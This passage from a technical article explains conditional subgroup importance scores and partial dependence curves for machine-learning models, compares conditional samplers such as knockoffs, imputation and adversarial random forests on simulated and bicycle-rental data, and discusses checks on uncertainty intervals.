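$$\text{cs-PDP}_j^k(x) = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in subgroup } k} \hat f(x, x_{-j}^{(i)}).$$

Molnar and colleagues draw a separate curve for each leaf, covering only the range of $X_j$ found in that leaf, with a bold line over the middle half of the values. The resulting plot has several short, overlapping curves and shows where the data are dense.

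Unlike the importance scores, these curves should not be averaged into one. With a perfect grouping, weighting each subgroup's curve at every $x$ by the subgroup's share of rows with that value would produce the conditional PDP, including its misleading slopes for unused features. The 2021 preprint argues against aggregating the curves for this reason.

Separate curves avoid the problem. If the model doesn't use a feature, changing its value doesn't change any prediction, so the feature's curve is flat in every subgroup. Molnar and colleagues simulated a target that depends only on $x_1$ and added a second feature, $x_2$, whose correlation with $x_1$ is about 0.72. The conditional PDP of $x_2$ slopes upward. A tree of depth 2 instead gives four flat curves, because the model doesn't respond to $x_2$. Their heights differ because predictions are higher in subgroups with a higher $x_1$.

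A second theorem extends the claim of Theorem 1 from the scores to the curves, but it must be interpreted even more carefully. For $\hat f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with independent features, a split on $x_2$ shifts the curves of $x_1$ up or down even though the effect of $x_1$ is the same everywhere, so comparing slopes is usually safer than comparing heights.

### Do several curves describe the model better than one?

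Molnar and colleagues tested how closely the curves reproduce the model's predictions, which they call model fidelity. They measure it as the mean squared difference between the prediction for a row and the height of the curve at that row's value of $X_j$, so lower values mean higher fidelity. They compared the curves with the PDP and the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which shows the kind of curve that Zhu and Apley's importance score is based on.

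They used six regression data sets with between 1,000 and 8,000 rows, trained the models and trees on 70% of each, and measured the error on the rest. The table shows the mean error across features for random forests of 500 trees on four of the data sets.

| Data set | PDP | ALE | cs-PDP, depth 1 | cs-PDP, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 43.98 | 43.38 | 30.36 | 26.47 |
| Pollen | 10.83 | 12.33 | 9.09 | 8.29 |
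| Satellite | 4.78 | 4.82 | 4.19 | 3.36 |
| Wine | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The cs-PDPs in the table use transformation trees. CART did slightly better on the pollen and satellite data at depth 2, and slightly worse on the wind data. On the other two data sets all the errors were tiny and nearly equal. Linear models and nearest-neighbour models gave similar results to the forests.

The drop from about 44 to 26 on the wind data is large, but the test compares several curves with one, as Molnar and colleagues acknowledge. Reading a prediction from a PDP requires only the value of $X_j$, while the cs-PDPs also require the row's subgroup, which carries information about the other features.

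The simulation with the unused feature shows how large this advantage can be. If $x_1$ is standard normal and the model is $x_1$ itself, the PDP of $x_2$ is a flat line with an error of 1. The tree splits $x_1$ at −0.815, 0.085 and 0.905, and the four resulting flat curves have a calculated error of only 0.12. Since $x_2$ has no effect, the whole improvement comes from knowing roughly where $x_1$ lies. Model fidelity is thus a reasonable measure of how much the whole plot conveys about the predictions, but weak evidence that any single curve describes the feature's effect more accurately.

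### The bicycle rentals again

The main application again uses the bicycle rental data and a random forest, but with nine features. Correlation is a poor guide to dependence in these data. Temperature and humidity have a correlation of only 0.13, but a forest trained to predict each feature from all the others explains 66% of the variance of temperature and 42% of that of humidity. Weekday and holiday together determine whether a day is a working day, so the CFI of the working-day feature must be zero. The year is almost independent of the other features, which explain 10% of its variance.

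Molnar and colleagues chose transformation trees of depth 2, because for most features the score changed most between depth 0, which is PFI, and depth 2. Temperature and year had the highest PFI. The score of the year stayed the same within subgroups, as one would expect of a nearly independent feature, while the score of temperature fell. The tree for temperature split on season and humidity:

| Subgroup | Importance of temperature | Effect of temperature |
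|---|---|---|
| Winter | Important | Own curve |
| Spring and fall | Important | Own curve |
| Summer, humidity up to 67.3% | Negligible | Slightly negative |
| Summer, humidity above 67.3% | Zero | None |

A single CFI would have shown that temperature matters less once the other features are known, but the subgroups also show where it stops mattering. The curves help explain the scores. On humid summer days the curve is flat, so the model doesn't respond to temperature there.

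The ordinary PDP and the ALE plot both rise up to about 25 °C and then fall. The fall is weaker in the PDP, which Molnar and colleagues think may be due to extrapolation to hot winter days. Neither plot shows that the response on hot days depends on humidity.

However, the finding about humid summer days rests on few observations. The test set has about 219 days, so if a quarter fall in summer, the two summer subgroups share about 55 days. Blesch and colleagues independently support the broader pattern. Using hourly rental data and a different way of drawing replacement values, they found that conditioning on season alone drastically reduced the importance of temperature.

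The effect of season changes even more. Its PDP shows about 4,500 rentals a day in spring, summer and fall, and about 1,000 fewer in winter. When the tree splits the days by temperature, the differences between seasons become much larger, particularly on cold days, and the seasons have similar predictions only on warm days. (The published figure's legend and caption give different split temperatures, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.) An analyst who saw only the PDP would conclude that spring, summer and fall are interchangeable, which is wrong for days of the same temperature.

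### Dependence is not the only reason to split

A feature's effect can still differ within subgroups that remove dependence. A later paper that Bischl co-authored, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023), chooses regions in which the features interact as little as possible. Its example is the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals, which differs between working days and other days. Every day has the same 24 hours, so the hour is practically independent of the type of day. Splitting on working day would therefore barely improve a tree that predicts the hour, and without that split the cs-PDP would average the two patterns.

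Conversely, regions with few interactions can contain strongly dependent features, and PDPs computed there would still extrapolate. Herbinger and colleagues' framework also works with ALE curves, which largely avoid extrapolation. An analyst who wants to understand a model's effects may therefore need to look for both dependence and interactions.

### Where the trees fail

Trees divide data at thresholds, but many features depend on each other smoothly. Molnar and colleagues illustrate this with two standard normal features that have a correlation of 0.9. Splitting reduces the extrapolation, but the features remain correlated within every leaf, and the problem disappears only when each leaf contains a single point.

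The table shows the calculated size of the remaining error, assuming squared error, a coefficient of 1 for the shuffled feature, prediction errors unrelated to the features, and the best possible splits. The correlation is the pooled value within leaves.

| Number of leaves | Importance score | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (PFI) | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
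| 8 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Exact conditioning (CFI) | 0.38 | 0 |

The first split removes most of the gap between PFI and CFI, but at a depth of 2, where the tree is still readable, the score is still 50% too high. It then lies between the two measures and can't be interpreted exactly as either. Blesch and colleagues saw a similar weakness in a modified version of König and colleagues' audit simulation, in which all relationships were originally linear. They wrote that the subgroup method "seems unable to properly adjust its marginal measures", while their own method came close to the correct relative scores.

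The method works less well when a feature depends on many others. If a feature is the sum of nine others, a tree that splits once on each of them along every branch needs $2^9 = 512$ leaves. At 30 observations per leaf, that requires at least 15,360 training rows, and the tree would still only separate high from low values of each of the nine features. People also couldn't realistically read 512 subgroup descriptions, so the method would lose its main advantage over less transparent samplers. Molnar and colleagues recommend examining the dependence structure first and using subgroups only for features that depend on a few others.

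## Choosing a conditional sampler and checking the result

When trees fail, the analyst needs another conditional sampler, a procedure that draws replacement values for a feature given other variables. If the replacement values ignore part of the dependence, the model extrapolates again and the conditional importance score moves towards PFI. If they stay too close to the original values, the score is too low.

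There is a partial exception for features that add nothing to the others. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that the estimated CFI of such a feature goes to zero as the data grow if either the sampler or the model is right. They call this property double robustness. It guards against false discoveries, but not if both the model and the sampler are wrong, and it doesn't help with the size of the score when a feature matters. The regression with two cancelling terms depended on irrelevant features, so it would need a good sampler to get a correct CFI.

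### A simulation with known answers

Nobody knows the true CFI of a feature in real data, so Molnar and colleagues simulated data for which they could compute it. The target was

$$Y = X_1 X_2 + \sum_{j=1}^{10} X_j + \varepsilon,$$

and every feature except $X_1$ was standard normal. They generated $X_1$ in four ways:

- independently of the other features
- as $X_2$ plus noise
- as the sum of the nine other features plus noise with standard deviation 5
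- in steps, with a mean of 3 if $X_2$ is positive, −3 if only $X_3$ is positive and 0 if neither is, and noise with standard deviation 1, 2 or 5 respectively.

They used 300 or 3,000 rows and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They fitted the samplers on two thirds of the rows and measured importance on the rest. The model was the true formula, so any systematic error came from the sampler. Besides subgroups and knockoffs, they tested imputation, in which a random forest predicts $X_1$ from the other features and the analyst adds a randomly chosen residual (one of the forest's prediction errors) to the prediction.

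The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated importance of $X_1$ with 3,000 rows and 10 features. The exact CFI in the second column is calculated from the formulas.

| Dependence of $X_1$ | Exact CFI | Subgroups (transformation trees) | Imputation | Knockoffs | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| On $X_2$, linear | 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 37.40 |
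| On nine features, linear | 100 | 900.68 | 140.98 | 810.78 | 1548.37 |
| In steps | 9.5 | 1.00 | 144.77 | 626.80 | 1156.32 |

The square roots of these numbers give each method's typical error. With steps, the true value is 9.5 and the typical error is 1 for subgroups, 12 for imputation, 25 for knockoffs and 34 for PFI, so only the subgroup score is usable. With nine linear dependencies, the true value is 100 and the typical error is 30 for subgroups, 12 for imputation, 28 for knockoffs and 39 for PFI, so subgroups are only a little better than PFI.

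Step-shaped dependence suits trees, since two splits recover the three groups exactly. It also violates imputation's main assumption, that residuals have the same spread everywhere. Mixing residuals from the three groups would by itself raise the expected score from 9.5 to about 20, which accounts for most of imputation's error. In the setting with nine linear dependencies, the noise has the same spread everywhere, and imputation does best. The simulation therefore mainly shows that each sampler works where its assumptions hold, and it provides little evidence about which kind of dependence is common in practice.

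Molnar and colleagues recommend imputation with random forests for features that depend on many others, and subgroups in all other cases. In their results with 90 features, 3,000 rows and nine linear dependencies, however, knockoffs had the lowest error, at 185 compared with 438 for imputation. Sample size also matters, since with 300 rows and 10 features in the same setting, subgroups had an error of 2,624, barely below the 2,740 of PFI.

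The pattern was similar when they replaced the true formula with a trained random forest. This also let them include the older method by Strobl and colleagues, which shuffles within the forest's own trees. With 3,000 rows, the older method underestimated CFI in every setting, even when $X_1$ was independent and plain shuffling would have been correct.

A further experiment varied the maximum depth of the subgroup trees from 1 to 10. Deeper trees gave estimates closer to the true CFI and showed no overfitting. An analyst who wants an accurate overall score should therefore grow deep trees and fit a separate shallow tree for the subgroup descriptions and effect curves.

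### Comparing the altered data with the original

Comparing results with known answers requires simulated data, so for real data Molnar and colleagues measured how well each sampler preserves the joint distribution of the features, which they call data fidelity. They fitted the sampler on 40% of the rows, used it to replace one feature's values in another 30%, and compared those rows with the remaining 30%, left unchanged. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples through the similarities between pairs of rows and is close to zero when both samples come from the same distribution. They used 42 public data sets, up to ten features from each and 30 random splits, which gave 12,210 results per method.

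A regression that allowed for differences between data sets and features put subgroups with fully grown trees first, ahead of knockoffs and imputation. The mean ranks are much closer together (lower is better):

| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| No change to the feature | 2.50 |
| Subgroups, transformation trees | 3.51 |
| Knockoffs | 3.70 |
| Subgroups, CART | 3.76 |
| Imputation | 4.25 |
| Interval steps, as in ALE plots | 4.61 |
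| Plain shuffling | 6.82 |

Knockoffs rank between the two kinds of tree. They did very badly on a few data sets, which affects the regression more than the ranks, so consistency may be the better argument for subgroups. Trees of depth 2 did about as well as knockoffs in the regression.

Data fidelity can show that a sampler is bad but not that it is good, because it tests only whether the replacement values fit the rest of the row. A good replacement must also carry no information about the original value beyond what the rest of the row provides. Leaving the feature unchanged gets the best rank, but as a sampler it would give every feature an importance of zero. A knockoff that closely tracks the value it replaces has the same flaw. This probably happened in König and colleagues' audit simulation.

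The benchmark also left out all categorical features, because the knockoff and interval methods can't handle them properly. Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022) included some in *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*. They simulated 12 features, of which six influenced the target and six were only correlated with one of those six, and checked how often each method ranked the six relevant features on top. Subgroups, knockoffs and refitting without the feature all came close to a perfect ranking as the sample grew, while PFI levelled off below it.

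In a separate test of knockoffs, the relevant feature had ten categories. Gaussian knockoffs, which treat the categories as numbers, detected it in only about half of the runs even with 7,000 rows. Sequential knockoffs, which draw categories from a fitted multinomial distribution, detected it in about 90% of runs with 2,000 rows. The Gaussian version rarely produced false positives, so the analyst would see no warning that an important feature appeared unimportant.

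### The samplers available in 2026

For several years, an analyst who wanted conditional importance in R had to combine single-purpose packages. In March 2026, Burk and colleagues described xplainfi, which provides four kinds of sampler through one interface.

| Sampler | Suitable features | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Numerical | Fast, but assumes that the features are jointly normal |
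| Conditional inference trees | Numerical and categorical | No assumption of normality, but needs a tree for each feature and conditioning set |
| Adversarial random forests | Numerical and categorical | Flexible, but takes more time and memory |
| Knockoffs | Mostly numerical | Come with a significance test, but work only for CFI |

An adversarial random forest learns the joint distribution of the features. The algorithm first shuffles each column separately to make fake rows, then trains a forest to distinguish them from the real rows. The forest can do this only by splitting where features depend on each other. The algorithm then draws new fake rows from the leaves and trains another forest, repeating until the forest does no better than guessing. At that point the features are approximately independent within each leaf. To sample $X_j$ given $X_G$, one picks a leaf at random, with higher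 probability for leaves that better match the values in $X_G$, and draws $X_j$ from that leaf. The same fitted forest works for every conditioning set, which makes it convenient for RFI.

Blesch and colleagues tested this sampler in their 2025 paper with ten correlated normal features and 1,000 observations, repeated 10,000 times. With the minimum leaf size set to 20 observations, a test at the 5% level wrongly flagged an irrelevant feature in about 5% of runs. Smaller leaves made the test too conservative, and larger leaves produced too many false positives because the replacement values did not preserve all of the dependence. Minimum leaf size plays the same role as tree depth in the subgroup method. On mixed data, the adversarial forests performed about as well as sequential knockoffs and ran faster, especially with 20 draws per row.

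The paper compares the forests to subgroups only in the modified audit simulation, where the linear relationships are hard for trees to model. Knockoffs also failed there, giving zero importance to a feature that the target depends on. The results could well have been different with step-shaped dependence. Lukas Burk and Marvin Wright helped write the paper and also wrote xplainfi, so its inclusion of the method is not independent support.

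In April 2026, Borgonovo and colleagues published a different approach, which they had submitted to a competition in 2024. They convert each feature to normal scores, so that its median becomes 0 and its extremes fall in the tails of a normal distribution. They then predict the feature of interest from the others, add shuffled residuals to the predictions, and convert the sums back to the original scale to get replacement values. These values always stay within the feature's observed range. If the converted features are jointly normal, the values also follow the correct conditional distribution. A variant uses knockoffs instead of shuffled residuals.

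They repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation with ten features, where a correlation of 0.9 lowers the exact CFI of the first two features from 0.167 to 0.033. Both versions came close to the exact values for linear regression and neural networks but varied more for random forests. They did not test subgroups.

Their results on real data are less reassuring. They fitted a linear regression with interactions to Boston house prices and measured the importance of ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots. Its PFI was about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. The score fell to 0.72 with shuffled residuals and to 54 with knockoffs. Both samplers avoid unrestricted shuffling and rely on the same assumption, but their scores differ by a factor of 75. ZN is zero in most districts, so no rescaling can make it normally distributed, and neither score is very trustworthy.

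Reyero Lobo and colleagues are sceptical of Gaussian samplers in general because covariances are difficult to estimate in practice. They prefer to shuffle residuals on the original scale. This requires that the distribution of the residuals not depend on the other features, an assumption that was violated in the step-shaped simulation.

*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) uses TabPFN as its conditional sampler. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables that outputs a whole predictive distribution in one pass. The conditional randomization test draws many replacements for a feature and checks whether the real values relate to the target more strongly than the replacements do. The test needs no knockoffs, but its validity still depends on how accurate the conditional distribution is.

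### A worked example

Burk and colleagues demonstrate xplainfi on 5,000 simulated rows with $Y = 2X_1 + X_3$ plus a little noise. All features are standard normal, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$ but no effect on $Y$. They train random forests and compute PFI and the knockoff version of CFI. The columns for the true model contain calculated values.

| Feature | PFI, true model | PFI, forest | CFI, true model | CFI, forest with knockoffs |
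|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 8 | 6.67 | 2.88 | 3.06 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.152 | 0 | 0.004 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 1.82 | 2 | 1.87 |

The PFI of $x_2$ is positive because the forest uses it a little as a proxy for $x_1$. Its CFI is practically zero, with a p-value of 0.11 after adjustment for testing several features. $x_1$ is nearly four times as important as $x_3$ by PFI, but less than twice as important by CFI.

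The CFI of $x_1$ is the only score for a relevant feature that is higher for the forest than for the true model, probably because of the knockoffs. For the true model, the score is four times the average squared difference between $x_1$ and its replacement. An exact conditional draw has a covariance of $0.8^2 = 0.64$ with the original value, so this average is $2(1 - 0.64) = 0.72$ and the score is 2.88. A standard Gaussian knockoff has a covariance of 0.6 with the original, which gives an average of 0.8 and a score of 3.2. The forest's 3.06 should therefore be compared with 3.2, and it is lower, like the forest's other scores for relevant features. The discrepancy is small here, but it has the same source as the much larger one in the audit simulation.

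### Checks before trusting a score

Molnar and colleagues recommend fitting any sampler on different rows from those used to measure importance. A flexible sampler can reproduce a feature's value in a row it was fitted to, making the importance score too low. The xplainfi examples create the sampler from the full data set. This is harmless for a covariance matrix of four features and 5,000 rows, but riskier for a deep forest on a small data set.

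Replacement values are random, so a single draw per row adds noise to the score. In the 2025 simulations by Blesch and colleagues, averaging over 20 draws instead of one made the tests more powerful and their error rates more stable, especially in small samples. More draws can't compensate for a small test set or a poor sampler.

The right measure of uncertainty depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to a learning procedure, which produces a somewhat different model from each new sample. A company that wants to know which features its deployed forest relies on can keep the forest fixed and compute an interval from the losses on the test rows. A researcher who wants to know whether temperature matters for rentals has to refit the model on several splits of the data. *Imputation Uncertainty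 in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) stresses that intervals from a single model are too narrow for claims about the process that generated the data.

Refitting creates a complication of its own, because the splits share training rows and the scores are therefore not independent. If $s^2$ is the variance of the scores over $k$ splits, the usual variance of their mean is $s^2/k$. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio (2003) replaces it with

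$$\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2.$$

With 15 splits into two thirds for training and one third for testing, this makes the interval almost three times as wide. Burk and colleagues offer the correction for all their measures but warn that its coverage is still imperfect and that it is experimental for measures other than PFI. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found poor coverage in a related problem, cross-validation intervals for a model's error. Across up to 1,850 data sets, nominal 95% intervals contained the true error only 55% of the time on average, and about 76% with the correction. An importance score is a difference between two errors, so there is little reason to expect better coverage for it.

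A good interval also doesn't make an unsuitable measure suitable. In another run of the xplainfi example, with boosted trees and importance measured in $R^2$, the corrected interval for the PFI of $x_2$ was 0.0005 to 0.0017, which excludes zero. This result is correct for the boosted trees, which do use $x_2$ slightly, but treating it as a finding about the target would be a false discovery.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that, even with the right measure, the usual normal approximation fails for features whose true importance is exactly zero, because the variation in the estimated score vanishes along with the score. They propose a corrected test. Testing many features also makes false positives more likely, so the p-values need adjusting. With 12 irrelevant features and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%.

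Finally, it helps to run a second sampler and to look for features whose correct score is known. Burk and colleagues' comparison of xplainfi with fippy, a Python package, on the bicycle data shows why. They coded the categorical features as integers and used the Gaussian sampler in both packages. The PFI scores agreed, but the CFI scores for year and working day differed. They attribute this to small differences between the implementations and to the use of a normal distribution for categorical features.

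Integer codes can hide a dependence from a Gaussian sampler. If weekday is coded from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday, the average code is 3 for both Monday to Friday and the weekend. Apart from holidays, the correlation between weekday and working day is then zero, so the sampler draws one almost independently of the other. But weekday and holiday together determine working day exactly, so a clearly positive CFI for working day would show that the sampler is bad, without a second package.
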